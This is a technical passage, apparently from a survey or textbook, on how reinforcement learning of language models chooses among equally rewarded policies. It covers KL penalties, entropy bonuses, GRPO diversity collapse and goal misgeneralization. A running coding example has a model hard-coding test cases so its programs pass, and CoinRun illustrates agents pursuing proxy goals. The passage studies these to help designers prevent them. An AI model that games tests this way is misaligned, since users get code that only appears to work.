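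Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, analyze a learner that has to estimate its gradients from experience. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates what each action is worth and an actor changes the policy accordingly. If each state has its own parameters, this actor's updates match natural policy gradient. All weights start at zero, so every action is equally likely at first. The paper compares the learner with $\bar\pi$, the optimal policy that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in each state. It proves that, with high probability, every policy $\pi_i$ along the way satisfies

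$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and the divergence is an average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits.

The bound does not grow with the length of the run, so the learner cannot drift without limit toward a single favorite. But it is very loose. In a problem with one state, four actions, two of them tied for best, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 101, which would allow one of the tied actions to become as rare as one in $10^{88}$. Hu and colleagues call this a weak bias and do not prove convergence to $\bar\pi$. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and that the critic collects many samples before each policy update.

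### The claim that reinforcement learning stays near its starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a similar claim for the training that language models receive. Their Theorem 5.2 covers a pass-or-fail reward over a finite set of outputs. Under suitable conditions, it states, policy gradient converges to the best policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, out of those the model can represent. The proof treats each round of training as two operations:

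1. Condition the current policy on passing, which gives a target distribution $q_t$.
2. Choose the model's new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \pi_{t+1})$.

In the coding example, the first operation gives a target of 80 percent A and 20 percent B. The model can represent distributions as close to this target as we like, so the second operation moves the model to it in one round.

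A real policy-gradient update takes only one small step toward the target. The paper's appendix allows for inexact rounds if their errors have a finite sum. The ordinary gradient doesn't meet this condition in the coding example. Each round's error is at least the remaining failure rate, which falls roughly as one over the number of steps, so the errors have an infinite sum. This explains how the ordinary gradient can end at "always write A" even though the 80–20 mixture is closer to the base model.

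A finite total would not guarantee the closest policy either, although the appendix states that it does. One inexact round could leave A and B equally common, and exact rounds after that would keep them equal. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: the theorem requires a family of policies with a particular geometry (an exponential family), which neural networks generally lack.

The experiments support a more modest claim, that reinforcement learning preserves a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of examples. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement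 learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them considerably.

To study the cause, they built ParityMNIST, a small task with deliberate ties. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so five answers are correct for every image. They first trained the network on this task together with a clothing-recognition task, then continued with the digits alone and measured how much clothing recognition it lost. The KL divergence from the starting model on the digit task predicted this loss with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so a fitted curve explained 96 percent of the variation. For the language models, the figure was 0.71. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved predicted the loss much less well, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.58.

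Two further comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning stays closer because the model trains on its own samples, which are outputs it was already likely to produce. A variant of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved much like GRPO even though it ignored failed responses. A method that learned from failures but used a fixed set of responses behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

However, these experiments cannot distinguish the filtered model from a more concentrated policy. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward any passing answer, however unlikely it was before. In the coding example, training on copies of B leads to a KL divergence of 3.51, well above the natural gradient's 1.90 and the ordinary gradient's 2.12, so either rule would look conservative by comparison.

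One result suggests that reinforcement learning did not reach the closest policy. For ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which distribution over correct answers was closest to the starting model, and they used it to label examples for supervised fine-tuning. The network trained on those examples forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. If forgetting depends on KL divergence, as they argue, then reinforcement learning ended somewhat further from the starting model than necessary.

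### What happens when training uses samples

The derivations for the coding example use exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a limited number of sampled outputs. This adds randomness, which can make one program more likely than another even if they start out equally likely. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety among correct outputs diversity collapse.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a choice among several good options that each earn a reward of 1 and one bad option that earns 0. The policy is a softmax with one logit per option. Their Theorem C.1 states that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, sampled REINFORCE and GRPO converge with probability 1 to a policy that always picks the same good option.

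In its basic form, REINFORCE samples one output and raises its logit if it earns a reward. It does this even when every output passes and the exact gradient is zero. With A and B at 50 percent each and a step size of 0.1, a single sample of A moves the split to about 52.5 to 47.5. GRPO makes no change when all the responses in a group pass, so the split between A and B can change only while some responses still fail.

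The proof has a gap because it requires the odds of each other option against the leader to fall on average at every update. With A and B evenly split and a step size of $\eta$, a passing sample under REINFORCE multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{-\eta}$ or $e^{\eta}$ with equal probability. The average of these factors is greater than 1, so the odds rise slightly on average. The theorem's conclusion still seems plausible for GRPO, because its average update favors whichever program is ahead. Under REINFORCE, the random steps become tiny once one program dominates, so a long run should spend most of its time with one program dominant, though the leader might occasionally change.

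Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate how strongly GRPO favors the leader. Their Theorem 4.2 states that a correct output's expected contribution to the gradient is proportional to its current probability. For a softmax over separate outputs, Theorem 4.3 then gives the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct outputs at each update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big),$$

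where $K$ is the number of sampled responses and $A^+$ is the advantage that all correct responses share. This is the ordinary-gradient law again, with sampling averaged out. Lochab and colleagues infer that the gap grows faster and faster, but $A^+$ shrinks as failures become rare, so the growth eventually slows. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the spread of rewards within the group. In the coding example this changes the speed of training but not, on average, its path, so the table for the ordinary gradient still applies.

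Sampling makes it hard for a rare program to recover. If B has a probability of 1.4 percent and GRPO samples eight responses, about 89 percent of groups contain no B. In those groups, B's logit stays the same while the logits of other passing programs can rise. This helps if B is the hard-coded program, but a rare general program would disappear in the same way.

Lochab and colleagues checked the theory on a model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with five random seeds from each of three starting points.

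| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output won the five runs |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader, every time |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader, every time |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output three times, the others once each |

So training concentrated on one output even when the starting probabilities were equal, and which one was a matter of chance. The concentration was not complete after 300 steps. From the mildly uneven start, the remaining variety was about what one would see if the leader had 91 percent of the probability among correct outputs. Five wins in five runs is limited evidence that the leader always wins, since a leader that won only 60 percent of the time would still win all five about 8 percent of the time.

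In a multi-step experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent moves through a two-dimensional grid with four equally valuable regions and chooses when to stop. The policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four regions, even with an added reward for randomness.

### Why the theorems reach different conclusions

Several of these results concern something called policy gradient, yet they predict different outcomes because they make different assumptions about each update.

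| Result | Gradient | Update | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cayci | Exact, natural | Continuous | The closest best policy |
| Hu and colleagues | Natural, estimated from many samples | Small steps | Within a fixed KL divergence of the most even best policy |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Exact, ordinary | A full projection each round | The closest best policy |
| Coding example | Exact, ordinary | Continuous | The most common passing output |
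| Dang and colleagues | Sampled, ordinary | Small steps | A single good output, partly by chance |

Collapse can therefore happen without sampling. In the coding example, exact ordinary gradients push B's probability toward zero because they update common outputs faster. Sampling matters most when the leading outputs start with almost equal probabilities. If those probabilities start exactly equal, exact gradients of either kind keep them equal, but sampled gradients break the tie.

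Sampling can also remove outputs when the update rule would otherwise keep the ratios. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a KL-penalized objective that rewards only the correct outputs that appear in an initial sample. If the coding model samples eight programs, A has a 36 percent chance of not appearing and therefore earning no reward, and B has a 78 percent chance.

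The word "collapse" also causes some confusion. Gai and colleagues prove that if every correct output receives its reward, each one gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. They count this proportional gain as a cause of diversity collapse because the most common correct output gains the most, but the ratios between correct outputs do not change. In the coding example, A would gain four times as much as B and remain four times as common.

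### Which assumptions fit language-model training

Language-model training matches none of these theorems exactly. Its use of sampled gradients is closest to the setting of Dang and colleagues and of Lochab and colleagues. In the language-model runs of Shenfeld and colleagues, each update drew 64 responses to each of eight prompts, and training used each batch only once or twice, which is far from the full projection their theorem assumes. They also used the optimizer AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so the updates followed neither the ordinary nor the natural gradient.

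A language model also doesn't have a separate logit for each program, because the same parameters affect every program it writes. An update that makes one general program more likely will probably make similar ones more likely too. So the example with twelve general programs may overstate the risk if training in effect treats them as one approach.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy with this sharing in mind, as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In a language model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizably different methods. Their Theorem 1 states that GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy, with high probability, as long as accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem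 requires the learning rate $\eta$ and the response length $L$ to satisfy

$$\eta \ll \epsilon_{\text{clip}} < 1 \ll L \ll 1/\eta \ll L^3,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ limits the size of each update. A learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens would fit. It also predicts concentration within far fewer steps than a response has tokens, which seems fast. The ordinary-gradient ratio in the coding example grows slowly near the end of training, and without explicit constants in the conditions it is hard to say how well the prediction applies to a particular run.

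Huang and colleagues found that models from the Qwen and Phi families improved for a while and then abruptly lost accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. This happened with all five training recipes shown, including two that penalized moving away from a reference policy. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of strategies. If a model also starts to fail its training problems, it has left the optimal set, and theories about ties between optimal policies can't predict what it will do next.

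Other evidence from language models is less direct, because many papers measure diversity with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Dang and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning could lower pass@k for larger $k$ while single-response accuracy improved. But for independent responses to one problem, pass@k depends only on the model's accuracy on that problem. If A and B are both correct, a model that always writes A has the same pass@k as one that writes A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. A falling pass@k mostly shows that the model now solves some problems reliably and others hardly ever. Lochab and colleagues compared the equations in correct solutions, which is more direct evidence about ties. A version of GRPO that rewards an even spread over correct answers produced up to 45 percent more variety, so plain GRPO had apparently left some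 correct solutions very rare.

Despite these uncertainties, a designer can make a rough forecast by sampling the starting model and auditing the responses that pass. In 1,000 samples, the coding model would produce about 150 passing programs, of which about 30 would be hard-coded. If training preserves ratios, about 20 percent of the final programs will be hard-coded. If it concentrates on the most common passing program, which in this case is not hard-coded, almost none will be. If 60 percent of the passing samples were the same hard-coded program, the two forecasts would be 60 percent and nearly 100 percent. Zhang found that the share of wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps, which is compatible with either pattern.

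The designer should run this audit separately on easy and hard prompts, because an audit of the easy prompts alone would miss hard-coding that spreads from the hard ones. On a hard prompt, the starting model may never write a correct general program, so training can reinforce only hard-coding. Since all prompts share the same parameters, hard-coding may then become more common on easy prompts too, even those where the general program started well ahead.

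## Choosing among best policies with an explicit penalty

A designer who does not want to leave tie-breaking to the training algorithm can add a term to the objective that scores equally rewarded policies differently. In language-model training, the usual choice is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the base model:

$$F_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\tilde r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

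The objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each unit of KL divergence. For any $\beta > 0$, it has exactly one best policy, and the designer can write down a formula for it.

### The unique optimum and its limit

Multiply the reference probability of each output by $e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}.$$

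Solving this for $\tilde r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$F_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. If the reward is random, as when a reviewer catches only some programs, $\tilde r(y)$ is the average reward for output $y$.

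In the coding example with $\beta = 0.2$, passing multiplies a program's base probability by $e^5 \approx 148$ before rescaling. The optimum is about 77 percent A (the general program), 19 percent B (the hard-coded one) and 4 percent C (the failing one). A and B get the same factor, so A stays four times as common as B at every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ only shrinks C's share, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the model writes A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. This limit is the filtered model $\pi_*$, which exact natural policy gradient also reaches in this example.

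Dymetman proves with an identity that the filtered model is always the fully passing policy closest to the base model. If the base model passes with probability $P$, every policy that always passes satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_*) + \log(1/P).$$

For the policy that always writes A, the first term is $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$, so with the penalty the filtered model scores only $0.22\beta$ higher than that policy. With $\beta = 0.001$, the difference is about 0.0002 of reward, which may well be too small to detect in a run of limited length.

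The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret on its own, so Dymetman recommends choosing a target pass rate $\mu$ and computing

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-P}{P}}.$$

For a target pass rate of 90 percent, $\beta$ is 0.23 if the base model passes 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If all prompts share a single $\beta$, the target pass rate therefore varies with the base model's pass rate on each prompt. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy passes only 13 percent of the time on a prompt where the base model passes once in a thousand attempts.

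### A margin matters only relative to β

In the inspected variant, B earns 0.9 on average, so there is a margin of $\Delta = 0.1$. The formula for the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_\beta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Probability of B, tests only | A to B, with inspection | Probability of B, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.3% | 6.6 to 1 | 12.6% |
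| 0.1 | 20.0% | 11 to 1 | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 30 to 1 | 3.3% |
| 0.02 | 20.0% | 594 to 1 | 0.2% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. Always writing A is the only policy that maximizes the designed reward, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective still hard-codes one program in eight. A designer who knows the margin but not $\beta$ can't tell which row applies.

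To keep B below a share $\eta$ of the programs that are either A or B, the margin has to be at least

$$\Delta \ge \beta\left[\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

For $\eta = 0.01$, this is about $3.2\beta$, or 0.64 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.064 at $\beta = 0.02$. If the base model wrote B four times as often as A, it would be $6\beta$. The earlier $\varepsilon/\eta$ rule is much stricter because it covers every near-optimal policy, not just the exact optimum.

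A smaller $\beta$ also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at $\beta = 0.001$ the optimum is effectively a single solution. If a mistake gave B 0.01 more reward than A at that setting, B would end up about 5,500 times as common as A, despite starting out a quarter as common.

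The formula also describes an idealized objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many algorithms, including GRPO, optimize surrogates that only approximate it. A run with that $\beta$ may therefore differ from the table, so a designer should check the table's predictions.

### Why training may miss the filtered model

If the filtered model is the limit, a designer might try to train toward it directly. Dymetman's Theorem 3.1 shows why one obvious way to do this fails. As $\beta$ falls to 0, $\pi_\beta$ approaches $\pi_*$ in three senses: each output's probability converges, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) goes to 0, and so does the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_* \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. In the coding example, the total variation distance and the forward divergence are both about 0.037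 at $\beta = 0.2$. But the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_*)$ is infinite for every $\beta > 0$, because $\pi_\beta$ gives positive probability to C, which has probability 0 under $\pi_*$.

A language model with a softmax output gives every text some probability, including the failing ones. Its reverse divergence from the filtered model is therefore infinite for all parameter values, so this divergence is useless for comparing them. The ordinary penalized objective avoids the problem by using $\pi_\beta$ as its target, but the designer then has to make $\beta$ small to get close to $\pi_*$.

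Dymetman uses a toy model to show what can go wrong. The outputs are the 27 three-token sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences pass, and the base model passes about 35 percent of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It cannot represent the filtered model because the third token cannot depend directly on the first. Dymetman computed all gradients exactly, which rules out sampling noise as a cause.

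| $\beta$ | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% of cases |

The filtered model gives about 49 percent of its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, but the trained policy gives them almost none. At small $\beta$, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although another bigram policy achieves 0.37.

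Dymetman attributes the collapse to the restricted policy class. This explains the first stage, because a bigram policy that always passes can produce at most one sequence for each middle token, and so at most three in total. The restriction does not explain the second stage, from three sequences to one. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions also always passes and is closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it scores higher on the penalized objective at every $\beta$. Gradient ascent must have become stuck at a worse policy.

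Dymetman reports a related failure in a class that does contain the filtered model. Starting from the base model with a small $\beta$, exact gradient ascent still collapsed toward a single output because of the steep early gain from passing more often. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse substantially, so lowering $\beta$ gradually may help. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the policy later moves back toward the filtered model slowly, because once nearly every output passes, the force that restores a rare program is proportional to both $\beta$ and that program's current probability.

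Restrictions on the policy can also favor the wrong behavior. Suppose the coding model unavoidably writes a failing program 2 percent of the time when it attempts A, but can write B perfectly. This difference in reliability acts like a difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy still attempts A about four times as often as it writes B. At $\beta \approx 0.013$, it attempts each equally often, and at $\beta = 0.005$, it writes B about 92 percent of the time. So if hard-coding is easier to do reliably, a base model that favors A does not ensure that the best policy also favors A.

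### Other ways to aim at the filtered model

Some methods replace the reverse divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains toward the filtered model with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse. In tests on theorem proving in Lean, where a computer checks each proof, settings near the forward end gave the best chance of finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, and settings near the reverse end gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. The toy model has the same trade-off, since the bigram policy with the lowest forward divergence passes only 39 percent of the time.

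*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL, a penalty that compares the trained and reference models only on their passing outputs. Moving probability from C to A and B is therefore not penalized as long as the ratio of A to B stays the same. The paper proves that the exact optimum is then the filtered model for every $\beta > 0$, whereas an ordinary KL penalty always leaves some failures. In practice, the method samples from the reference model and discards prompts on which no sample passes. It therefore doesn't directly constrain the trained model on those prompts, where the incentive to hard-code may be strongest.

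Both approaches could make the final distribution more predictable, but neither makes the target safer, because the filtered coding model still hard-codes one program in five.

A KL penalty also preserves the ratios between tied outputs only if nothing else in the objective favors one of them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The copy favors outputs that resemble the answer it was shown, and common answers are shown more often. Suppose that showing the copy A doubles its probability of writing A, showing it B doubles its probability of writing B, and 80 percent of the answers shown are A. By the paper's formula, with $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal ratio of A to B rises from 4 to about 5.7.

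A small test used 100 actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned the reward. GRPO with any positive KL penalty covered both groups, but self-distillation collapsed onto one of them however strong the penalty was.

### Entropy bonuses and equal shares

Another common term is an entropy bonus, $\tau H(\pi)$, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is large when a policy spreads its probability widely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the identity that connects it to the KL penalty:

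$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

If the reference policy produces every output equally often, the last sum is a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{\tilde r(y)/\tau}$. The base model's higher probability for A no longer has any effect, so with only three possible outputs and $\tau = 0.2$, A and B each get 49.8 percent.

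The optimal policy also gives some probability to failing outputs, and there are usually far more of them. If C stood for a million different failing programs, the optimal policy at $\tau = 0.2$ would pass only 0.03 percent of the time. The designer would have to lower $\tau$ to about 0.056 for the policy to pass 99 percent of the time. The right setting depends on how many outputs exist, so a bonus over whole texts is hard to tune.

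As $\tau$ approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the one Lochab and colleagues call uniform-correct, which never fails and gives every accepted output the same probability. The optimal policy never equals it at a positive $\tau$, because the formula still gives failing outputs some probability. Lochab and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 is therefore too strong in claiming that the uniform-correct policy is the exact optimum for all sufficiently small $\tau$. In the proof, they treat the entropy gained from a small probability $\epsilon$ of failure as proportional to $\epsilon$, but it grows like $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is larger than the lost reward once $\epsilon$ is small enough.

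Their second argument for equal shares is robustness. If some change makes up to $s$ of $n$ accepted outputs unusable, a policy with equal shares keeps at least $1 - s/n$ of its probability on usable ones, and no other policy guarantees as much. A designer could read "unusable" as "unacceptable". Equal shares are then the best choice for someone who knows only how many accepted outputs might be unacceptable, though the guarantee is weak if that number is most of them.

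Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, a modified GRPO, to reach the uniform-correct policy. It leaves the total credit for the correct responses in a group unchanged but gives more of it to those with low probability under the current model. The uniform-correct policy is the unique optimum of the exact objective for any positive weight on the added term.

The experiments compared UCPO with plain GRPO on mathematics problems. The headline result is a 10-point gain in Pass@64 on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. With UCPO, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 percent instead of 70, solving three more problems. An entropy-based bonus also reached 80 percent with that model. With Qwen2.5-7B, UCPO raised the score from 43 to 57 percent, but the entropy-based bonus reached 60. Averaged over five benchmarks, UCPO had the highest Pass@64 for all three models, sometimes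 by a small margin. UCPO also produced more varied correct solutions on average than plain GRPO, while the two entropy-based methods did not.

Two other remedies have similar targets. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In the coding example with $\beta = 0.2$, B would need a bonus of $0.2\log 4 \approx 0.28$ to become as common as A. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes each outcome's final share proportional to its reward. In their two-dimensional grid, this recovered all four regions and reduced the error in the final distribution by about a factor of nine.

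Proportional shares considerably weaken the effect of a margin. If a reviewer catches B one time in ten, A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, so B's share is $0.9/1.9$, or 47 percent. If the reviewer catches B half the time, B's share is still a third. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the designer could increase the margin's effect by lowering $\beta$.

### The safety cost of counting outputs

These methods are meant to increase variety among correct answers, and in their experiments, any answer the tests accept counts as correct. If the tests also accept B, the formulas increase B's share too. The cases below use the plain tests and compare the filtered model with equal shares.

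| Passing programs and base probabilities | B's share, filtered model | B's share, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| One A (0.12), one B (0.03) | 20% | 50% |
| One A (0.12), nine variants of B (0.03 in total) | 20% | 90% |
| Twelve variants of A (0.12 in total), one B (0.03) | 20% | 8% |
| One A (0.03), one B (0.12) | 80% | 50% |

Splitting B into variants doesn't change the filtered model, which depends on how often the base model hard-codes. Equal shares, however, depend only on the number of variants. That could be a serious problem for code, because a program that handles only the test cases can return anything on other inputs. If it can return any of 1,000 values for one untested input, there are already 1,000 variants of B.

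Equal shares do better in the last row, where the base model usually hard-codes. But the designer would have to know that the base model does this, and a 50 percent rate of hard-coding would rarely be acceptable anyway. Neither formula includes the intended reward. A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies, and an entropy bonus weights each behavior by the number of outputs that show it, so either one selects good behavior only if those tendencies or numbers happen to favor it.

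### Training on uncertain rewards

A designer can also express doubt about the reward itself. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward with a probability distribution over several candidate rewards. Their method, ROSA, samples $n$ outputs, takes the highest score among them under each candidate reward, and averages these scores. A varied set of outputs does well because only the best output counts under each candidate reward.

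Suppose each candidate accepts exactly one output, and no two accept the same one. The paper proves that if the designer considers the candidates equally likely, the optimal policy produces each of these outputs equally often for any $n \ge 2$. If the designer considers some more likely than others, the shares also depend on $n$. For two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the shares are 90 and 10 percent when $n = 2$, but about 58 and 42 percent when $n = 8$.

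In the largest experiments, the paper trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary policy gradient and two cautious methods, one of which used the lowest of the eight scores. Another experiment used four rewards, each for correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy.

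For the coding model, a more natural doubt is that the tests may be too lenient. Suppose the right reward accepts both A and B with probability 0.9, and only A with probability 0.1. Always writing A is then the unique optimum, because both candidate rewards accept A. The probability-weighted average of the two rewards has the same optimum and a margin of 0.1, as the reviewer does.

Taking the best of several outputs weakens this protection, however. A set of outputs fails the stricter reward only if all $n$ are B. If the model writes B with probability $p$, its expected loss is $0.1p$ under the simple average but $0.1p^n$ under ROSA. A learner that stops 0.01 below the maximum can therefore write B up to 10 percent of the time under the simple average, but up to 75 percent of the time under ROSA with $n = 8$. ROSA suits a user who will see several outputs and choose the best, but seems a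 poor fit where every output has to be acceptable.

### What a safety claim needs for each choice

With a KL penalty, the designer needs to know what share of the reference model's passing outputs is unacceptable, for each kind of prompt that matters. If the designer checks 300 passing outputs and none is unacceptable, they can be 95 percent confident that the share is below about 1 percent. The coding model passes 15 percent of the time, so getting 300 passing outputs takes about 2,000 samples. On a prompt where the model passes once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 300,000.

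By the formula, the exact optimum under a pass-or-fail reward makes no output more than $1/P$ times as likely as it is under the base model. With $P = 0.15$, a bad output that the base model writes once in a million times stays below seven in a million. With $P = 0.001$, it could become up to a thousand times as likely. To use any of these limits, the designer needs reason to believe that the model can represent the optimum and that training gets close to it. If the claim relies on a margin, the designer also needs the value of $\beta$.

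With an entropy bonus or equal shares, the designer needs to know how many distinct good and bad outputs earn the maximum reward, which an ordinary audit of the base model does not show. If there were one good program and a thousand bad variants, each with a base probability of one in a million, the bad variants would together appear about once in a thousand samples from the base model, but equal shares would give them 99.9 percent of the probability. Real training might never sample, and so never reinforce, most of the bad variants, but the designer would then be relying on incomplete training for safety.

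Training on uncertain rewards makes the outcome depend on the list of candidate rewards. At least one candidate must give the bad behavior a low reward and carry enough weight to affect training, and the good behavior should do well under all of them. The base model must also produce the good behavior often enough for training to reinforce it.

With only the plain tests, neither a KL penalty nor equal shares would bring B down to 1 percent of the coding model's passing programs. A designer who needs that limit has to give B less reward or use a KL penalty with a reference policy that writes A at least 99 times as often as B.

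## Testing behavior that the training reward left open

The largest ties in reward are between policies that differ only on prompts left out of training. If a coding model will receive a million such prompts and can answer each with either a general program or a hard-coded one, $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ policies behave identically on every training prompt. A KL penalty computed only on the training prompts can't distinguish them, and neither can a reviewer who reads only the programs written during training.

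The same parameters produce all of a neural network's behavior, so what it learns on the training prompts affects how it responds to other prompts. The reward does not determine what carries over, so the designer has to find out by testing.

### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

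In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward throughout training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call the unwanted goal in such a pair a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to much the same behavior as the intended goal in most training situations but to very different behavior in some new ones. A proxy goal can arise even when the reward contains no mistake, as in CoinRun, where the agent earned its points for reaching the coin.

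### What agents seek when the training goal is missing

An agent that has learned to reach a red cross could be seeking red things, crosses, or any object. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such tasks and then tested which unfamiliar objects they preferred. Each agent moved through small mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal object, and others trained on one and then a second. Some mazes also held a worthless distractor.

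The study covers more than 100 training sequences and 298 agents. Every agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

The agents' choices were fairly orderly, although nothing in the reward required this. For agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object about 90 percent of the time. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second.

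Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Let $w$ list the feature values, and let $\phi$ have a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for the rest. If all features are equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes $w$ to approximately

$$w' = w + \frac{v - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$$

where $v$ is the value that the goal object has at the end of the stage. This is the smallest change to $w$ that gives the goal object that value, much as the natural gradient reaches the closest best policy. With $v = 8$ and all values starting at zero, training on a red cross and then on a red diamond gives the following.

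| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| After the red diamond | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

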